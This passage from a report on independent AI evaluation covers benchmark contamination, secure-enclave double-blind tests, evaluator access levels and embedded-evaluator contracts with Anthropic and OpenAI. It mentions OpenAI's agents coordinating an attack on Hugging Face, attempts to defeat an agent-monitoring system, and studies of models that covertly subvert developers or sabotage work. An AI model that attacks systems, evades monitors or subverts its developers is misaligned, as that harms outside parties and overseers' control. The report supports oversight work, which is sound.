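- **Harness:** The evaluator used the same harness for both, or says clearly that each model had its own.
- **Budget:** Both models had the same number of tokens and attempts and the same feedback. If a score was still rising at the limit, it is a lower bound.
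- **Refusals:** Safeguards were on for both models or off for both, and the report gives the number of refusals.
- **Cheating:** Someone looked for it in both models' runs, and the report gives the score with and without the suspect successes.
- **Test awareness:** For tests of behaviour, the evaluator could read the same kind of reasoning from both models.
- **Margin of error:** The interval for the gap doesn't include zero. If it does, the test hasn't shown which model is better.
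- **Interests:** The report says who ran each test, who chose the harness, and whether either developer paid.

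## Keeping the test questions private

A model that has already seen a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident because developers train on huge amounts of internet text, which includes public benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study as strong evidence of contamination in about half of the 31 models that study covered. It also cites a study that found contamination inflates scores more when more of the test leaks and when the model is larger.

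Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders have to trust that the questions are sensible, the answer key is right, and the owner treats all developers alike. People found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro only because those tasks were public.

Dangerous subjects are a second reason for secrecy. ISED points out that a good test of weapons knowledge may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons. It suggests sharing these only with vetted people who need them, and giving everyone else a description of how the owner made and checked the dataset, perhaps with some invented examples.

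The owner of a test has to keep its questions from developers to prevent contamination and from the public to prevent misuse. Sharing the Virology Capabilities Test only with the large developers keeps it away from would-be attackers but doesn't stop a developer from training on it.

The effect of a leak also depends on the test. Training on the answers to a virology test makes a model look more dangerous, so a developer has little reason to do it deliberately. Training on the prompts in a refusal test can teach a model to refuse those prompts and few others, which makes it look safer than it is. Owners of refusal tests therefore have more reason to worry about cheating.

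### Ways to share or withhold a test

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who holds the model | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Everyone | Developer | Anyone who can use the model |
| Public part, private remainder | Everyone sees part; the owner keeps the rest | Developer | Anyone for the public part; the owner for the rest |
| Licence under contract | Owner and licensed developers | Developer | The owner, if it can also test the model |
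| Developer's interface, no data kept | Evaluator; the developer's computers receive them but shouldn't store them | Developer | Evaluator |
| Reserve questions in rotation | Owner; each set is exposed to some extent when used | Developer | Owner |
| Secure computation | Evaluator | Developer | Both can check which software ran; only the evaluator can check the grading |

For an open-weight model, the problem mostly disappears, since evaluators can test it on their own computers.

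Owners who publish part of a test have to decide how much to keep back. ISED thinks they must keep back a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones and train on those. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public.

When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the developer's computers receive every question in plain text. The developer can promise not to log the questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues worry that questions could still end up in training data by accident, though they cite no case of this happening. Both groups include Google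 staff, and Google sells the cloud service they propose as an alternative.

Rotation limits the damage from a leak. If an owner retires each set of questions after using it, a developer that kept a copy gains little. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, and the owner has to pay for many more questions.

### Licensing and the FrontierMath dispute

A licence lets a developer run a test whenever it likes, but the owner has to trust the developer to follow the terms. The January 2025 dispute over FrontierMath shows the risk when those terms are informal and few people know about them.

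Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them into online tools such as Google Colab. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25 percent of the problems, and a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Its author believed most of them had expected that the questions would stay private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark.

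Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could therefore run the full benchmark in-house as often as it liked.

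Epoch said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly. But the contract didn't stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch told only some of them. Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch accepted that this was a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

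Some commenters wanted that promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because it was unclear how anyone could check it and people often train on test data without noticing. Others objected that a company can exploit a test without training on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 training methods on small models, runs the benchmark on each, and uses the highest-scoring method for its next large model. It has tuned the large model to the benchmark, even though none of the questions appeared in the training data.

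Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. This seems the right standard, because relying on a developer's honesty is less reliable than using a test the developer couldn't have prepared for.

Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they started work. It has since been much more open. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had: all 290 problems in the main set, solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 hardest problems, with solutions. OpenAI kept its privileged access, but readers can now take it into account.

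A licence for a safety benchmark should close the gaps in this agreement. It should state in writing which of the developer's staff may see the questions, forbid the developer from using the questions to train models or choose between training methods, and require it to report leaks. The benchmark's owner should also withhold some questions from the developer to check whether the developer's models score as well on them.

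### Detecting a leak

One way to detect contamination is to put a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters, in every published copy of a test. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on one of those copies. But people may copy the questions without the string, so a model that can't reproduce it may still have seen them.

Evaluators can also compare scores on old and new questions. Suppose a benchmark's 200 questions have been in circulation for two years, and the specialists who wrote them write 200 new ones on the same topics. Model A gets 80 percent of the old questions right and 55 percent of the new ones. The new questions may be harder, so the evaluator also tests model B, which finished training before the old questions existed. Model B gets 50 percent of the old questions right and 45 percent of the new ones.

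A's score drops by 25 points and B's by 5. If B's drop reflects the difficulty of the new questions, the same difficulty explains 5 points of A's drop and leaves 20 unexplained. The 95 percent interval for those 20 points runs from about 7 to 33, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Without a leak, A would have scored about 60 percent on the old questions. If A always correctly answers questions it has seen, about half of the old questions must have leaked to raise its score to 80 percent, since 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.

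This calculation assumes that the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models. An evaluator can check this by testing several older models instead of one. In a refusal test, contamination would show up as a higher refusal rate on the old harmful prompts than on the new ones.

Epoch's results show why the adjustment for difficulty matters. Epoch compared the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions with those Epoch had held out. On the main set, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 42 percent of the held-out ones, which looks suspicious. But on the hardest problems, it solved 25 percent of those OpenAI had and 55 percent of the held-out ones. Epoch didn't find either difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern on the hardest problems for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which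 solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 others.

A leak can't explain better results on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Those problems may have been easier, or the difference may be due to chance. Models from Anthropic or Google would make a useful comparison, because their developers had no privileged access to either group.

### Secure computation

In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tried a way to test a model without either side seeing the other's material. They used a secure enclave, a protected environment that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that never leaves the hardware.

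The chip also produces a hash, or fingerprint, of the software running in the enclave. Changing even one line of the software changes the fingerprint. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. An evaluator can therefore check what software will handle its questions before sending them.

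Trask and colleagues describe a test in seven steps:

1. The developer and evaluator agree to work together. The developer prepares its model and the code to run it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them pays for an enclave, usually from a cloud company, and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect. If the software is open source, they can work out the expected fingerprint by building the software themselves.
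4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange a dummy model and dummy questions to practise with.
5. Both upload their real material and code to the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, but the hidden code may use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose.

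The sixth step is needed because an enclave protects its contents from the cloud company but not from the software running inside it. If the developer's code could connect to the internet, it could send the questions to the developer.

#### The pilots

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, ran one of the two pilots. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on reserve prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate that no model had ever processed, including some about chemical and biological weapons. AVERI decrypted the replies and its staff graded them. In the other pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the tests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,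 frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies.

Neither pilot used a dedicated biosecurity benchmark, though a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the British AISI came closer to doing so. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how AISI tested a model on biology questions in an enclave, with Anthropic able to see the evaluation code but not the questions. The trial was only a rehearsal, using GPT-2, which was already public, and five rows from a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilots were the first in which both sides had confidential material to protect.

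According to the newsletter MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. So while the pilots showed that the method can work, the public learned nothing about the model from them.

#### What the enclave doesn't guarantee

Normally, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to read an enclave's contents. But in the pilots, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running, and outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system to check its fingerprint. AVERI also couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them.

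These gaps matter most if Google was determined to steal the prompts. The pilots protected much better against an accidental leak, which is probably more likely. Renting the enclave from a different cloud company would reduce the remaining dependence on the developer.

The method also has to work on larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models would need many machines connected securely. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's finding that the encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. They say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles, so a standard contract might help more than faster chips.

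Even a perfect enclave can't show that the questions are good or the grading is fair. If Google can't see the prompts or replies, it can't dispute a wrong grade or fix the exact failure the evaluator found. To address this, the evaluator could release a few failed prompts and then retire them, and let an independent expert review the rest.

An evaluator that can't see a model's weights also needs to know that those weights belong to the model people use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a related use of enclaves that would let users verify that they are interacting with a model that complies with the audit. They have built a prototype.

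### NIST's tests on blind data

A simpler solution is for both sides to trust the same outsider. NIST (2026) has launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme. Organisations provide datasets that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. NIST uses the same data and scoring for every model. The *AITE FAQ* says NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

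The programme isn't yet a source of safety benchmarks. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks, none of which tests for dangerous abilities:

- controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials);
- checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials);
- recognising public safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials).

When the programme launched in July 2026, NIST had results from only one model. It plans to expand to hundreds of tests but warns that, for now, a model's score may not predict how it will do on new data.

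Safety evaluators could copy NIST's rule of publishing the results of every system submitted, along with the name of the organisation that submitted it. Secret questions alone don't stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and advertising only the best score. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. If 27 equally good models took a test with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, just by luck. Under NIST's rule, readers would see all 27 scores.

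## Agreeing access and the right to publish

Private evaluators who test an unreleased model can't rely on a publication rule like NIST's. Before they start, they have to negotiate with the developer for access to the model, an explanation of how it works and permission to publish. The terms they get limit the conclusions they can justify.

### What an evaluator has to negotiate

Developers keep training a model until shortly before its release, so an evaluator has to agree with the developer which version it will test. An early version may lack abilities or faults that appear later. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors of o3 both early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final release candidates. Testing both lets an evaluator check whether early results still hold for the product people will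 use.

Evaluators also have to negotiate whether they can test a model without its safeguards and read its written reasoning, and whether the developer keeps their data. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company let some GPT-5 testers read the model's reasoning, gave biology and cyber-security testers versions with and without safeguards, and agreed not to keep data from testers who needed this.

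Documents and conversations with staff matter more when an evaluator reviews a company's argument than when it tests a model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR knew what the public wouldn't see. METR still had to accept many of Anthropic's statements in good faith, and it warned that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

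Evaluators often have very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers also usually limit how fast an outsider can use a model, which can reduce the time available for analysis. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 200 tasks ten times each, at 5 million tokens a run, for a total of 10 billion tokens. If the developer allows 100 million tokens an hour, the runs alone take 100 hours, or more than four days, and the evaluator has to start again if there is a mistake in the harness.

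### Who approves the report

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Under these terms, an evaluator can use its results for research but must submit anything it wants to publish for OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement and the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date.

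The definition of an unreleased model covers individual versions and snapshots. An evaluator who finds dangerous behaviour in an early checkpoint therefore can't freely publish that finding even after a later version goes on sale. The right to publish applies only to non-commercial uses, so a company that sells a benchmark may need separate permission to use its best-known results in advertising.

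OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing. Evaluators would have more protection if a clause limited refusals to those grounds and let them publish if the developer hadn't replied by a set deadline.

METR kept its private findings separate from its public ones in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR could base its conclusions on everything it had learned,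 though readers saw only part of the evidence. It also designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release, which removes the pressure of a launch date.

### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 because people had no common way to describe how much access an evaluator had. An EU code of practice, for example, asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate".

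| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | What it allows | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | Basic assurance and a search for vulnerabilities | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | Better-targeted tests and stronger elicitation | A release with a significant jump in capability |
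| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all the internal workings and can train the model further | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

If a model fails every question on a test of weapons knowledge, an evaluator with black-box access can report only that it failed with the prompts tried. The model may have been able to answer correctly but withheld the answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator might see that the model assigned a high probability to the right answer before giving a wrong one. With white-box access, the evaluator can train the model on similar questions and test it again. If the model still fails, it is much more likely to lack the knowledge.

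An evaluator needs less access to show that a model has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one. A black-box tester who gets a model to write working malware has shown that the model can do it. Limited access therefore mostly weakens reassuring findings, which are usually the ones a developer wants to publish.

Deeper access can also make results more precise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 55 percent of the time, an evaluator who asks it ten times will estimate that rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each answer can get the 55 percent directly.

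Developers have reasons to limit access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a firm that evaluates several companies might unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts, rooms for reading documents on site, and a single staff member to handle the evaluator's requests.

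#### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also tried to set a minimum standard for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND on the programme for its launch.

AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which sensibly ties access to the claim an evaluator wants to make. Someone testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests may need only the finished product, while someone testing whether it hides its intentions needs to see its reasoning. But a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about what is sufficient,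 so it helps that both can use the access levels to make more definite requests.

A trustworthy evaluation requires independence as well as access. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions for independence: frontier developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on other business because it also helps promote Anthropic's products.

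### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a well-documented example of how access terms shape a report. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They wanted to understand why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and how the agents coordinated the attack.

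METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI defined the period the investigators could cover, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

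They had planned to spend only two days on site, at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set.

The extra visits improved the findings. The investigators first took PHASEONE, a word the agents often used, to mean a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. A report based on the first two days would probably have included this mistake.

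Even so, they had far more material than they could read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, though this data omitted a small fraction of the agents' activity. The transcripts were extremely long, and each of the three would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them all on site. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as later saying that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

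#### Redactions and goodwill

OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR stated at the start of its report that, apart from what the text noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, which lets readers distinguish them from direct quotations.

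OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the draft's emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report. It stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it had first offered.

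An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if the developer has no power over the text, so a better contract wouldn't solve this problem. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and thought the law should require this for serious incidents if OpenAI wouldn't allow it voluntarily. Compulsory access would remove much of the evaluator's incentive to please the developer.

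### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Access also depends on what employees feel free to tell an evaluator. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation, and Balesni says he also helped investigate the breach.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The Free Press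 Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays the first report of the dismissals, notes that nobody had identified the information or the organisation that received it.

The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

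Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't given details that anyone could check. An employer can have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, and a real leak would damage the trust that outside access depends on. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him for how he helped an evaluator, which was his job, and he never learned what he should have done differently.

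The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but that hasn't happened. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week attempt by a METR employee and a Redwood employee to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

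It is much harder to find out whether employees have become more cautious, because an evaluator never learns about the conversations that didn't happen. An access agreement could help by stating what employees may discuss, whom they should ask if they are unsure, and that the company won't punish them for honest answers within those limits.

### The embedded agreements of autumn 2026

The September pledges of employee-like access left the details to be negotiated. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Some information, such as how a company trains its models, can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

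METR proposed its own terms on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on access and any redactions. In an October proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models, it also said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

#### Anthropic's three tiers

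Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, as part of a three-tier system. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some of that information, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions publicly. Third-tier evaluators also get access similar to an employee's.

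METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or model architecture. Anthropic excludes the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

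The six also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's reasoning before it publishes.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from Anthropic's approval while it judges Anthropic's work.

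Accenture's terms are less settled. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that in September Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", with the details still to be worked out. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

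OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo has the most detailed ones. Six of its staff will spend four months assessing four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
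- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will share relevant code and datasets with Apollo, along with the results of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not simply because the information might be unfavourable.

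METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's analysis of models in training is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares all seven arrangements.

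| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Access and contact with staff | Publication and redaction | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can dispute this publicly | NDTV, Clubic |
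| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | First tier, for narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve publication | NDTV |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | At an early stage; more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | ITPro, NDTV |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models covertly subvert their developer's intentions | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to, and Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions | Mowshowitz, UA.News |
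| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; preliminary agreement on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Reports to come | Mowshowitz, ITPro |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Reports to come | Mother Jones, ITPro |
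| OpenAI and Goodfire | Inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns | Mother Jones, ITPro |

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire's researchers may well make the models safer, but their involvement shouldn't count as outside scrutiny of OpenAI's decisions.

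#### Reporting what employees say

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it if it finds one, though OpenAI can redact confidential details. If Apollo doesn't have the records, it can ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

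The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken, and it is better than keeping the refusal itself secret. But it leaves readers without the most important fact, that the monitoring was off. They would have to guess from Apollo's account of its limitations how serious the missing information was.

Apollo's right to describe redactions is similar to METR's at Anthropic, but OpenAI can request broader redactions. Anthropic agreed in advance to a narrow list of what it could redact, whereas OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information in general, including the evidence behind a conclusion. A developer can plausibly regard almost anything it hasn't published as confidential.

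### What critics say about OpenAI's terms

OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its White House pledge. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised earlier in September. The METR agreement also falls short of METR's own proposal. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be less expansive.

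The main complaint is about contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

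This last restriction seems the most serious, because employees who want to report a problem confidentially are unlikely to do so if the evaluator has to tell their employer first. Interviews with approved employees still help evaluators understand how a system works, but they are a poor way to discover what a company would prefer to hide. An approved list has one advantage after the October dismissals, since the people on it know they have permission to talk.

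In a reply also reported by NPR, OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

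The lack of a standard doesn't fully explain OpenAI's restrictions, although the practice is new, as OpenAI says, and AEF-1 covers independent evaluations in general. METR had described the terms it wanted a month earlier, and Anthropic had already agreed to some of them. OpenAI could have adopted similar terms but chose narrower ones, which is perhaps defensible for a first phase.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticizes Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend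 most of their time keeping up with the documents.

His objection applies to Apollo as well, although its team has far more time than the one that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Six people working for four months have about 500 working days between them, while three people on site for six days had at most 18. With 500 days, a team can design its own tests, notice that something is missing and ask for it. It still can't cover everything a frontier developer does, so it has to choose a few questions and tell readers which ones it left out.

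### How to word a limited finding

Evaluators have been qualifying their findings for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a caveat from METR's predecessor about its tests of GPT-4. The predecessor said it would have to test the final version of the model, and do its own fine-tuning (further training), before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the version OpenAI launched. The caveat is a good example for other reports because it names the missing experiments, so readers know what would change the conclusion.

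Limited time mostly weakens claims that something didn't happen. Suppose an AI agent has produced a million transcripts inside a company, and an evaluator with time to read only 300, chosen at random, finds no sabotage. If sabotage occurred in 1 percent of the transcripts, the chance of missing it in all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, which still allows for nearly 10,000 cases.

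If the evaluator would recognise only half of the cases it read, the limit doubles to about 2 percent, or 20,000 cases. If the developer chose the 300 transcripts, the evaluator can't calculate a limit, because the developer may have left out the cases that matter. The same is true of interviews if the developer chose the employees.

The table gives some invented examples of claims that go too far and wording that the evidence would support.

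| Limit on the work | Wording that claims too much | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tested only an early version | The model can't carry out the attack | The version we received on 3 May failed in all 200 runs. We didn't test the released version |
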